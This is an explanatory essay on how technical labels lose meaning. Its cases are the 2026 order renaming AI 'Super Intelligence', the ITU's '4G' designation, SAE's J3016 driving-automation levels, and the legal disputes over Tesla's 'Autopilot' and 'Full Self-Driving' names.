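### "Super Intelligence"

"Superintelligence" has usually meant a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, and he signed an executive order to that effect a week later. Under the order, the executive branch will use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" and "will not acknowledge" the older terms (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as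 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*).

The order adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that this definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans, which includes spam filters. Calling a system superintelligent used to mean making a claim that no one had established for any system, but a federal official who uses the term now is claiming almost nothing about the system.

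This is a persuasive definition of "superintelligence", because the word still inspires awe but has lost its content. Stevenson also described the reverse operation, which is what happens to the technology when the official talks about the same machines as before but invites the public to feel differently about them. Trump was open about this purpose. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports him saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The definition is public, so anyone can look up what the term covers, but most people will hear it on the news instead.

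When marketers apply a technical term to every system in a field, the term no longer distinguishes one system from another. If agencies call every AI system "superintelligence", someone who is 10% confident that a particular system surpasses the best human minds will still be 10% confident after hearing an agency call it that. A forecast of "superintelligence by 2030" would also be true as soon as it was made, because existing systems would already qualify.

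When a term's meaning changes, people also lose a short way to state a position. The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) records. He was opposing the ban if the term is read in its older sense, but in the sense used in his own order he was supporting an industry, which supporters of the ban could also do.

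Companies can benefit from the same ambiguity. Hendrix lists Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the industry leaders who adopted the new name, because he used it on a quarterly earnings call. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has warned that people could hardly control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. An investor who heard both men would have to work out which kind of superintelligence Meta was offering.

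The White House has also applied the new name to earlier policies. Its fact sheet for the order refers to the Biden administration's "SI policies", so a future reader could conclude that Biden's administration had made policy for machines that didn't exist.

The damage so far is mostly to public discussion. The law firm Wiley points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording and scope. The technology gets a grander name without new duties for its makers, which fits the pattern of incentives. The legal meaning could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence.

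Usage is also divided. According to Inside the Suits, AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence" on 2 October, but had dropped "AI" entirely by 29 October. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a model that had reached or come close to superintelligence, which would preserve the older meaning under the new abbreviation.

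### Was the ITU captured?

The carriers captured the term "4G" for a while. It is less clear whether they also captured the ITU, which sold no phones and was following the way people already used the term.

The argument that carriers' marketing changed the meaning of "4G" starts with the timing. The ITU had worked towards a demanding standard for eight years. Less than seven weeks after announcing the results, it let companies that hadn't met the standard use the name, and those companies belonged to an industry that takes part in the ITU's work. The new wording required only a substantial upgrade, which excluded very little because any carrier could consider its own upgrade substantial. ABI Research's *The ITU Indirectly Admits That Its Use of "4G" Was Wrong* (2010) noted that the retreat was "buried in a multi-purpose press release".

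The opposite argument is that the ITU had no exclusive right to define "4G". Five days before the December statement, IEEE 802, the committee responsible for WiMax's underlying standards, objected in *ITU’s use of the term “4G” with respect to IMT-Advanced* (2010) that companies, governments and engineers already used "4G" for existing products and in technical documents, which the ITU's narrow definition now contradicted. It added that the ITU's own working party had earlier decided to recommend against using the term, to avoid such difficulties. On this account, the persuasive definition came in October, when the ITU attached a popular name to its own standard and declared the result "true 4G". Stevenson had taught his readers to watch for the word "true". The committee had interests on both sides, because WirelessMAN-Advanced, which gained from the strict definition, was also its technology.

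The ITU was probably doing its job, though clumsily. The working party had its reason for avoiding "4G" before the dispute began, so that reason didn't depend on which carriers would benefit. More importantly, the ITU didn't change the standard itself. *IMT-Advanced standards announced for next-generation mobile technology* (ITU, 2012) reports that the same two technologies held the designation when members agreed the final specifications in January 2012. An engineer could still find out exactly what IMT-Advanced required. If the ITU had lowered those requirements until HSPA+ passed, the charge of capture would be hard to reject. Phone buyers still lost out, because they could no longer tell from "4G", the only name most of them knew, which kind of network they were paying for.

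Wiley reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary AI standards for the US government, is updating its communications to include "super intelligence" (SI). NIST is doing so because the president ordered executive agencies to change their vocabulary, so it can't say that it is following common usage. It can still keep its technical definitions fixed under the new name, as the ITU did. Companies that work across borders would then have to remember that an American document about SI covers the same systems as a foreign standard for AI.

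## What the driving-automation levels define

SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts, publishes the six levels of driving automation, which researchers and companies have since used as a model for defining levels for AI. SAE classifies a feature by how its maker designed it to share the driving with a person. It sets no numerical requirements and tests nothing, whereas the ITU, for its 4G standard, relied on outside groups to evaluate each technology against numerical requirements.

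The definitions and the reasoning behind them appear in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016 and published in April 2021. SAE published a new edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), on 20 September 2026. It gives the levels new short labels but keeps their numbers, and it still bases each role on a feature's design.

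The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had sorted automated driving into five categories for a study of its legal consequences. SAE largely adopted them in the first edition of J3016, published in January 2014, and added a top level for features that work everywhere. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had announced its own levels, numbered 0 to 4, in 2013. Its Level 4 covered roughly what SAE divided into Levels 4 and 5, so for a while "Level 4" was ambiguous in the US. The US Department of Transportation later used SAE's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, made J3016 the de facto global standard.

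### The terms behind the levels

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE lists six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and alerting other people with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination and deciding when to leave are not on the list, so a navigation system that plans a whole journey automates none of the task.

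The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker designed a feature to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. It can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

The fallback is the response when a feature fails or leaves its domain. A person performing the fallback can keep driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that makes a crash less likely, but a system has to reach that condition by itself. Ideally it parks on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on, but after some failures the best it can do is stop in the lane.

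### Who does what at each level

| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Where the feature works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Person does one, system the other | Person | Person | Its domain |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Person | Person | Its domain |
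| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person | Its domain |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Its domain |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive |

At Levels 0 to 2, the person is the driver. SAE's public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation*, tells users of Level 1 and 2 features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". At Levels 4 and 5, anyone in the car is a passenger while the feature is on, even someone asleep in the driver's seat.

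At Level 3, the person becomes what SAE calls the fallback-ready user. This person doesn't have to watch the road or monitor the system, but must be able to notice an alert and take over. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without watching it. After the alert, the feature keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person is also supposed to notice obvious mechanical trouble without an alert, such as a burst tyre, but needn't notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

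Level 4 features can also ask a person to drive, so they are easy to confuse with Level 3 features. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, explains that a Level 3 feature needs the person to drive to keep the journey safe, while a Level 4 feature needs them only to reach the destination. If a Level 4 motorway feature asks a sleeping occupant to take over at the exit and gets no reply, it brings the car to a safe stop.

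SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) names this boundary as the 2021 edition's main clarification. The edition also added terms for people who help from a distance. Suppose a driverless taxi stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through its cameras and tells it that the object is an empty bag. The taxi is still Level 4, because the worker gave advice and the system did the driving. If the design instead relies on a remote worker to take over the driving when the system fails, the feature is Level 3, even with nobody in the car. An observer who sees an empty driver's seat therefore can't determine the level without also knowing what the remote staff are there to do.

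### Classifying the features of one car

SAE assigns a level by asking five questions about a feature:

1. Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis?
2. Does it do both at the same time?
3. Does it also watch for objects and events and respond to them?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does it work only within an operational design domain?

The first "no" among questions 1 to 4 puts a feature at Level 0, 1, 2 or 3 respectively. A feature that gets four yeses is Level 4 if its domain is limited and Level 5 if it isn't.

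SAE describes a single car whose features fall at several levels. If the car has ordinary cruise control, that feature is Level 0. It fails the first question because "sustained" means that a system responds to outside events as well as operating between them, and ordinary cruise control holds a set speed even when the vehicle ahead slows down. Automatic emergency braking is also Level 0, because it responds to an event but doesn't keep driving afterwards. Adaptive cruise control passes the first question because it slows down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but it fails the second because it doesn't steer, so it is Level 1.

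The car's highway assistance keeps its distance and also steers within the lane, but it recognises only some road events, so the driver has to watch for the rest. It therefore fails the third question and is Level 2. The traffic-jam feature performs the whole dynamic driving task in dense freeway traffic and needs no supervision there. When it meets a crash scene it can't get past, it asks the person to take over, so it fails the fourth question and is Level 3. If the maker improved it so that it could pull onto an empty shoulder by itself, it would still be Level 3, because it would need the person on stretches of road with no shoulder.

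The automated parking feature lets the owner get out and leave while the car finds a space. It is Level 4 because it doesn't need a person to supervise it or take over, but works only in certain car parks.

Other parking features have lower levels even though the car ends up in the same space. A feature that steers into the space while the driver works the pedals is Level 1. One that controls both steering and speed under the driver's supervision is Level 2. The driver may supervise from the pavement, holding down a button on the key, and is supposed to let go if a dog runs behind the car. A bystander might not be able to tell this car from the Level 4 car, since both can park with nobody inside.

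A level applies to the driving feature in use, not to the whole car. On one commute, a driver might start at Level 0, switch on Level 1 and then Level 3 on the freeway, and finish with Level 4 in the car park. An accurate description includes both the level and the domain, because "Level 4" alone could refer to a parking feature or a taxi service. Similarly, a model's benchmark score should be reported with the harness used.

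### Assignment by design intent

The maker assigns a feature's level to express the roles it designed the feature and its instructions to produce. SAE International states that the answers to the five questions "cannot be empirically derived", and that no practical set of tests could conclusively establish the level. Even someone who knew every journey a car would ever make might be unable to classify its features without knowing what the maker intended.

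SAE has a good reason for this. Whether a feature needs a person to perform the fallback depends on everything that could happen in its domain, and test drives cover only part of that. A failure during a test doesn't rule out Level 4 either, because a Level 4 feature can malfunction.

Because a level is based on design intent, it also doesn't change with circumstances. When a company tests a prototype of a Level 4 taxi, it usually puts a test driver behind the wheel to supervise and intervene, much like the driver of a car with a Level 2 feature. SAE says that calling the prototype Level 2 is nevertheless incorrect. Otherwise the same software would rise two levels when the company removed the test driver. Likewise, a Level 5 feature doesn't automatically become Level 4 when it encounters a road it can't handle.

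The rule is most useful when people neglect their role. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still its fallback-ready user. If roles depended on behaviour, a negligent person could escape the responsibility by ignoring it.

But a level doesn't measure how well a feature drives. One prototype might need rescuing every mile and another every ten thousand miles, and both would be Level 4 if their makers designed them to be. Of the nine parts of a milestone definition, J3016 specifies the system and the tasks in detail and leaves the maker to state the conditions. It sets no required success rate, the evidence is mostly the maker's own knowledge of its design and testing, and the maker is the resolver. Someone who bet on "a Level 5 car on public roads by 2030" might win because of a poor prototype if its maker sincerely designed the production version to drive everywhere.

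Outsiders can still dispute a level, but they need evidence about the design. For example, SAE considers it fair to deny that a feature is Level 4 if it occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback. A count of crashes wouldn't be enough by itself. One impassable road doesn't change a Level 5 feature's classification, but a reasonable person would doubt the maker's intention after a hundred. SAE doesn't say how many failures would show that a maker never designed the feature for the level it claims.

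*Driving Automation Definitions* treats a developer's stated level and domain as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. On this view, if the feature fails on one road, the developer has broken that promise, and lowering the feature's level afterwards would only excuse the developer. But J3016 is voluntary and has no procedure for enforcing such promises. A developer can also promise more in the product's name than in the technical paperwork, which is the usual complaint about Tesla.

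### Numbers that are not scores

The levels also don't measure safety. SAE describes J3016 as a convention for clear communication, with no requirements or judgement of performance. If a feature is Level 3 rather than Level 4, it needs a fallback-ready user, but SAE warns against concluding from this that the feature is "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

SAE also calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they are categories without a ranking. In SAE's account, a higher number doesn't mean that a feature is better, more sophisticated or due to arrive later. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A company that moved from shuttles to such a feature would drop a level despite making technical progress.

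The levels do have an order, even though they don't rank systems by merit. The five questions are cumulative, and from Level 0 to Level 4 the system takes over more of the work at each step. SAE writes of "higher" and "lower" levels and of a "step-wise progression" through them. From Level 4 to Level 5, however, the system's role stays the same and only the domain expands. SAE acknowledges that role and domain are independent and that it combined them into one set of levels for simplicity. People who see a scale from 0 to 5 will naturally take 5 as the goal, and few will read the explanation on page 36.

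Two further rules follow more directly from the idea of roles. First, levels are mutually exclusive, so each feature has exactly one, even if the car has several features. Second, levels are never fractional. A Level 3 feature that can reach a safe stop in most conditions is not a "partial" Level 4, and SAE rejects numbers such as 2.5 and 4.7, which would also rule out the "Level 2+" in some advertisements. Fractions make sense for a quantity such as speed, but a person in a moving car couldn't tell from "Level 3.5" whether they might have to take over.

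### Words SAE rejects

The 2021 edition lists popular terms that it avoids because people use them inconsistently or apply them to Level 1 and 2 features. "Self-driving" can mean that no driver is present, that nobody in the car is performing the driving task, or that a system is performing any part of that task, as adaptive cruise control does.

"Autonomous" has more problems. Robotics researchers used it for systems that make decisions independently, but some automated cars depend on communication with outside equipment, and SAE would call those cooperative. Lawyers associate autonomy with self-government, but even the most advanced driving system obeys its user's commands. Some people reserve the word for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states' laws use it for roughly Level 3 and above. A company could therefore sell a car that meets one state's definition of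 "autonomous" but does less than most of its buyers expected.

SAE also rejects the terms "unmanned", "robotic" and "automated vehicle", the last because it is the driving that is automated, rather than the vehicle. It dropped its own term "driving mode" as imprecise. The first edition had used that phrase for what later editions call the operational design domain.

The ITU's working party had also decided to advise against a popular term, "4G", but the ITU later applied it to its standard anyway. SAE kept to its decision to advise against "self-driving". It could not stop others from using the term, but it did not have to defend its own definition against theirs.

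### Stable levels and legal roles

J3016 has given engineers, lawyers and journalists a shared vocabulary that has changed little. The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), defined only the top three levels in detail. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) revised the text substantially but kept the level names, the numbers and the distinctions between them. Later editions added and corrected supporting terms. SAE marks technical changes in the margin or labels the whole document as revised, which helps readers notice if a definition has changed.

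SAE International replaced the short names in September 2026 to help people understand the differences between levels. Level 3, formerly "Conditional Driving Automation", is now "Automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving needed following an alert" or an evident malfunction. SAE warns that the new labels are not the definitions. The level numbers did not change, so an old contract that mentions Level 3 can still be understood, although a careful lawyer would also cite the edition.

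Legislators can also attach legal duties to the roles. SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal and notes that words such as "driver" may have a different meaning in law. But a legislature can take the distinction between a passenger and a fallback-ready user from J3016 and add its own rules, such as letting passengers sleep while requiring a fallback-ready user to stay awake and hold a licence.

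China has done something similar for manufacturers, using national levels that divide the roles much as SAE's do. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports the final text of the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Beike Finance's *自动驾驶新国标公示，要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平* (2026) described the draft in June. Makers would have to publish each system's level and limitations and, for Level 3, explain how to take over. Every system would also have to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Regulators had to write this second requirement separately because a level assigned by design intent can't establish how well a system performs.

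The draft also set minimum skills for each level. A Level 3 system had to handle intersections other than roundabouts, but a system could qualify for Level 4 without crossing any intersection if it could follow a lane, change lanes and steer around obstacles.

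## How the driving-automation levels were misused

SAE explains at length what its levels don't mean, but it can't make anyone use them as intended. Carmakers have presented the numbers as grades. Tesla told a regulator that its software was at a level that needs no testing permit, and sold it under a name that doesn't come from the levels.

### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, uses the term "Level 2+", and Mercedes-Benz uses "Level 2++". According to The Autopian's *There Is No Such Thing As 'Level 2++' Autonomy*, Mercedes dropped its Level 3 system to concentrate on its Level 2++ system. Drivers could look away from the road with the old system, but they have to keep watching with the new one. The Autopian compares the label to calling a bright six-year-old "Kid++", since a child who reads well still can't stay home alone for a weekend. Buyers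 who read "2++" as a score will think they are getting nearly a Level 3 system, but they get none of the freedom that separates Level 3 from Level 2.

The plus signs have some justification, because Level 2 covers both a car that keeps its lane on a motorway while the driver holds the wheel and one that steers hands-free through a city while the driver watches. Their makers understandably want to advertise the difference. According to a reader's comment on the article, "L2+" arose for hands-off systems limited to particular stretches of road, and "L2++" for systems that also worked elsewhere. If that is right, the plus signs indicate the operational design domain, which a seller could simply state. "Level 2, hands-free on mapped motorways" gives a buyer more information than "Level 2+" and doesn't suggest that the driver can watch a little less.

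SAE made this misreading likely by numbering the levels, and the car industry had its own reason to like the ranking. *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* argues that many people in car companies specialized in driver assistance, and that a progression through the levels meant they were already on the right course. Outside those companies, almost every developer went directly to driverless vehicles and barely used the existing assistance tools. The paper names Mobileye and Tesla as exceptions that worked on both.

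Officials have treated the levels as grades too. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for autonomous vehicles. In a memo quoted by International Business Times, it wrote that Tesla was at Level 2 and would need to drive one or two million miles per "driver interaction" to move higher. That might be a sensible condition for letting a company remove the driver, but no SAE level requires it. The levels depend on design intent, so the DMV should have asked what Tesla was trying to build.

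### Level 2 for the regulator

Tesla has used the name "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) since 2016. The last feature it promised in the package was City Streets, which extended the software's driving from highways to ordinary streets. By late 2020, a small group of customers was testing it in a version called the FSD beta. California's regulations classify vehicles at Levels 3, 4 and 5 as autonomous and require their makers to have a permit to test or deploy them. Level 2 features don't need either permit.

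Tesla wrote to the DMV in November 2020 that its Full Self-Driving beta couldn't recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather, among other things. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla wrote again in December, saying the software would remain Level 2 even after its release to all customers.

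Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that the beta was really Level 3 or 4. William Widen is a law professor, and Philip Koopman is an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles. Their shorter account, JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), gives the steps:

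1. J3016 sets a feature's level by what its maker intends the production version to do.
2. Tesla's website described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".
3. A system that can do this performs the whole driving task, including the fallback. Tesla promised it in "almost all circumstances" and not in all of them, which makes it Level 4 and not Level 5.
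4. A test driver who supervises a Level 4 prototype doesn't turn it into a Level 2 feature. Tesla called its customers "beta testers" and chose them selectively, as a company does when it is running a test.
5. The beta was therefore a Level 4 feature under test. If Tesla meant the customer to perform the fallback, it was Level 3, which California regulates as well.

Tesla's legal position was worse than if it had run an unlicensed test. California allows only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees to test autonomous vehicles, and designees drive the manufacturer's cars. Tesla's customers drove their own cars, so Widen and Koopman concluded that, in law, Tesla had deployed autonomous vehicles on public roads, apparently without ever applying for the permit. They added that Tesla couldn't avoid this conclusion by denying that it intended to deploy autonomous vehicles, because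 then it would be misleading the people who bought "Full Self-Driving".

Tesla had already answered the DMV in the December letter, part of which the electric-vehicle news site Electrek has published. Tesla didn't expect changes to City Streets that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system". It said it would develop "true autonomous features", at Level 3 and above, through its usual process of validation and early release. On this account, Tesla intended the production version of City Streets to need supervision, which makes it Level 2 under J3016's own rule. Widen and Koopman thought the letters left Tesla leeway, since a "final release" might never come, and they found no unambiguous statement that the beta itself was Level 2. That reading seems too strict, because Tesla wrote that the final release would "continue to be" Level 2, which implies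 that the beta already was.

The disagreement is about what counts as one feature. Tesla classified City Streets correctly if it is a driver-assistance product and the driverless software is a separate, later product, but Widen and Koopman's classification is correct if the two are stages of one product. Tesla sold everything under one name and promised continuous over-the-air updates, so an outsider could describe it either way. Design intent doesn't settle the matter, because Tesla could sincerely have intended City Streets to stay at Level 2 and its successor to reach Level 4.

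Tesla's later defence of its advertising doesn't make its design intent clear either. The Star's *Has Musk lied about self-driving Teslas?* (2025) reports Tesla's explanation that the phrases the state objected to came from "an aspirational webpage" meant to recruit engineers. An aspiration to build a car that needs no driver sounds very much like design intent. But the engineers were supposed to develop "future" features, which fits Tesla's view that those features were separate from the current ones.

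Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, also thought Tesla was breaking California's rules, but without rejecting its Level 2 classification of FSD. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, Smith (2021) separates a system's functional level, which is what the developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. He agreed that FSD was functionally driver assistance, but so is every prototype with a safety driver. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver would therefore cover no vehicles if needing a driver were enough to exempt them.

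California's law covers technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Smith suggests that a prototype arguably has this capability but can't yet use it safely, much as some children can drive. That reading alone would also cover many ordinary lane-keeping systems, which keep working unmonitored until something goes wrong. Smith excludes them by also considering the developer's aspiration, which he infers from what the developer says and does. In 2016 he was unwilling to put Tesla's Autopilot in the same category as Uber's prototypes, partly because Uber called its cars self-driving and Tesla didn't. By 2021 Tesla was calling its cars self-driving too, while warning its testers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that a public beta was necessary because internal testing couldn't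 cover every configuration.

| | Tesla | Widen and Koopman | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the beta | 2 | 4, or at least 3 | Functionally 2, aspirationally higher |
| Main evidence | Planned final release of City Streets | Public description of what FSD is designed to do | The name, the "beta" label and the instructions to testers |
| Status of the customers | Drivers using driver assistance | Not legally test drivers, so the cars are deployed | Test drivers designated by Tesla |
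| California rules that apply | None for autonomous vehicles | Deployment rules | Testing rules |

Smith also noticed that California's regulations cited an edition of J3016 that predated the sentence about test drivers in step 4. Widen and Koopman quoted the 2021 edition, so an important part of their argument rested on wording that California hadn't adopted. Smith's argument doesn't have this weakness because it relies on the purpose of the testing rules.

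The DMV at first accepted that the beta fell outside its rules. In January 2022, when more than 60 companies held permits to run test vehicles, it was "revisiting" that opinion, Hawkins reported for The Verge. It eventually took Tesla to a hearing over advertising, not unlicensed testing.

Tesla wanted one classification for the authorities and another for its customers. J3016 made this easy because the manufacturer assigns the level and nobody checks it. California also gave manufacturers a reason to choose a level below 3 by imposing its automated-driving duties only at Level 3 and above.

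### The California naming case

A company doesn't have to claim a level to make buyers expect a car that drives itself. SAE advises against the term "self-driving", but J3016 doesn't restrict what a maker may call a Level 2 feature. Musk once used a level to promote Tesla's cars, announcing in 2016 that every new one had the hardware for "Level 5 Autonomy". But SAE assigns levels to features, so hardware that still lacks its software doesn't have a level.

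California's DMV objected to Tesla's marketing from May 2021 onwards. In November 2023 it filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and over the claim that the person in the driver's seat need take no action (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had allowed them, and that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). An administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024).

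The hearing took place from 21 to 25 July 2025. Tesla contended that there was no direct evidence that its names had confused anyone. But a poll from its own expert showed that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by them, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026). The DMV argued that disclaimers and fine print elsewhere don't excuse a prominent term that misleads the public, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*.

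In a proposed decision issued on 20 November, the judge found that "Autopilot" belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading people through ambiguity, and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer's and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

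Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had also gone to court to overturn the finding. In its complaint, dated 13 February, Tesla calls the ruling "factually wrong" and "legally flawed" and wants the right to use both names again, ArcaMax reports.

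The DMV compared Tesla's advertisements with what the cars could do when the advertisements appeared, and the cars couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles. Under the other half of Widen and Koopman's dilemma, Tesla was misleading its customers if the software was only driver assistance. A regulator could establish that without settling the argument about features and design intent.

The remedy was modest, though, because American buyers still see the words the judge called false, now followed by a word that contradicts them. The DMV's announcement in February also came almost five years after the first advertisements at issue, compared with sixteen months for AT&T's "5G E", and Tesla benefited from the names for most of that time.

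### The buyers' lawsuit and the European name

Tesla's customers have had less success than the DMV. In August 2025, federal judge Rita Lin allowed California buyers to sue as a group over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Tesla made that claim on its website for almost eight years and made similar ones in a blog post, a newsletter and an earnings call. Lin acknowledged that such channels might not be enough for a traditional carmaker but thought Tesla's unusual advertising justified an exception, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025).

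The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed this on 16 October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the panel ruled that the plaintiffs couldn't show that every member of the group had been exposed to the statement. The panel didn't decide whether the statement was false, and the case is still pending. The drivers have asked the full court to review the decision, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. If the ruling stands, a company that spreads a claim over web pages, newsletters and press conferences will be harder to sue than one that prints the same claim on the box. The DMV, by contrast, could act on the wording without tracing who had read it.

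In October 2026 Tesla began calling the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. It kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the US, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains responsible for the car. Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) reports that Tesla offered the new name during talks in September, as part of a deal in which Germany supports its bid for EU-wide approval. The rest of the marketing hardly changed. The German page still says that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and ends with a section headed "The future is autonomous".

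The European version is more restricted than the American one, but both need an attentive driver, so the new name doesn't reflect a change of level. European authorities had more leverage because they could withhold the approval Tesla needed to offer the software in more countries, and Tesla gave up the name within weeks of the talks. In California, Tesla was already selling the software, so the DMV had to prove a violation first.

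### What drivers understand

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested whether a system's name alone affects what people think they can do in a car. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes the nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, carried out in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two names chosen at random from five: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. About 800 people therefore answered questions about each name. All five systems were Level 2, but the interviewers didn't describe them or mention the car brands.

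IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for every other name. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, and 3% with the others. Some respondents had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so the survey measures the name's reputation as well as its literal meaning. This distinction matters little to a regulator, since buyers have heard the news too.

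More people thought they could take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot than with Super Cruise, even though Tesla's manual forbade it, describing Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't require hands on the wheel, because it uses a camera to monitor the driver's eyes.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. IIHS later surveyed about 600 Cadillac, Nissan/Infiniti, and Tesla owners who routinely used these systems. It concluded in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* that many of them relied on the car too much.

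SAE's own vocabulary isn't easy for drivers either. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues compared the SAE terms with plainer ones in a July 2018 online survey, reported in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*. They showed the SAE terms and definitions to 111 people and the alternatives to 181. For each kind of automation, participants read the term with its definition and ticked which of four tasks they would perform themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. Each task correctly ticked or left blank earned a point.

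| SAE term | Proposed alternative | Which people understood better |
|---|---|---|
| No Driving Automation | Intervention Technology | SAE term |
| Driver Assistance | Assisted Driving | Alternative |
| Partial Driving Automation | Supervised Driving | No significant difference |
| Conditional Driving Automation | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | Alternative |
| High Driving Automation | Conditional Self-Driving | SAE term |
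| Full Driving Automation | Driverless | No significant difference |

The average score was 2.77 out of 4, compared with 2 for random guessing. On "Conditional Self-Driving", a system that does all the driving in limited conditions, people averaged only 1.62. The right answer was to tick nothing, so most of them expected to do work that the car would have done. This mistake is safer than the one IIHS found, but it suggests that people learn very little from the word "conditional".

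The comparison has flaws. Some pairs describe different things, since a test vehicle with a professional supervisor isn't a Level 3 car. The respondents averaged about 62 years old and came through notices on two transport research groups' websites, so they may not be typical drivers. They also had the definition in front of them, which a buyer looking at an advertisement usually doesn't, so the average buyer could well do worse.

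### Other ways to label and regulate

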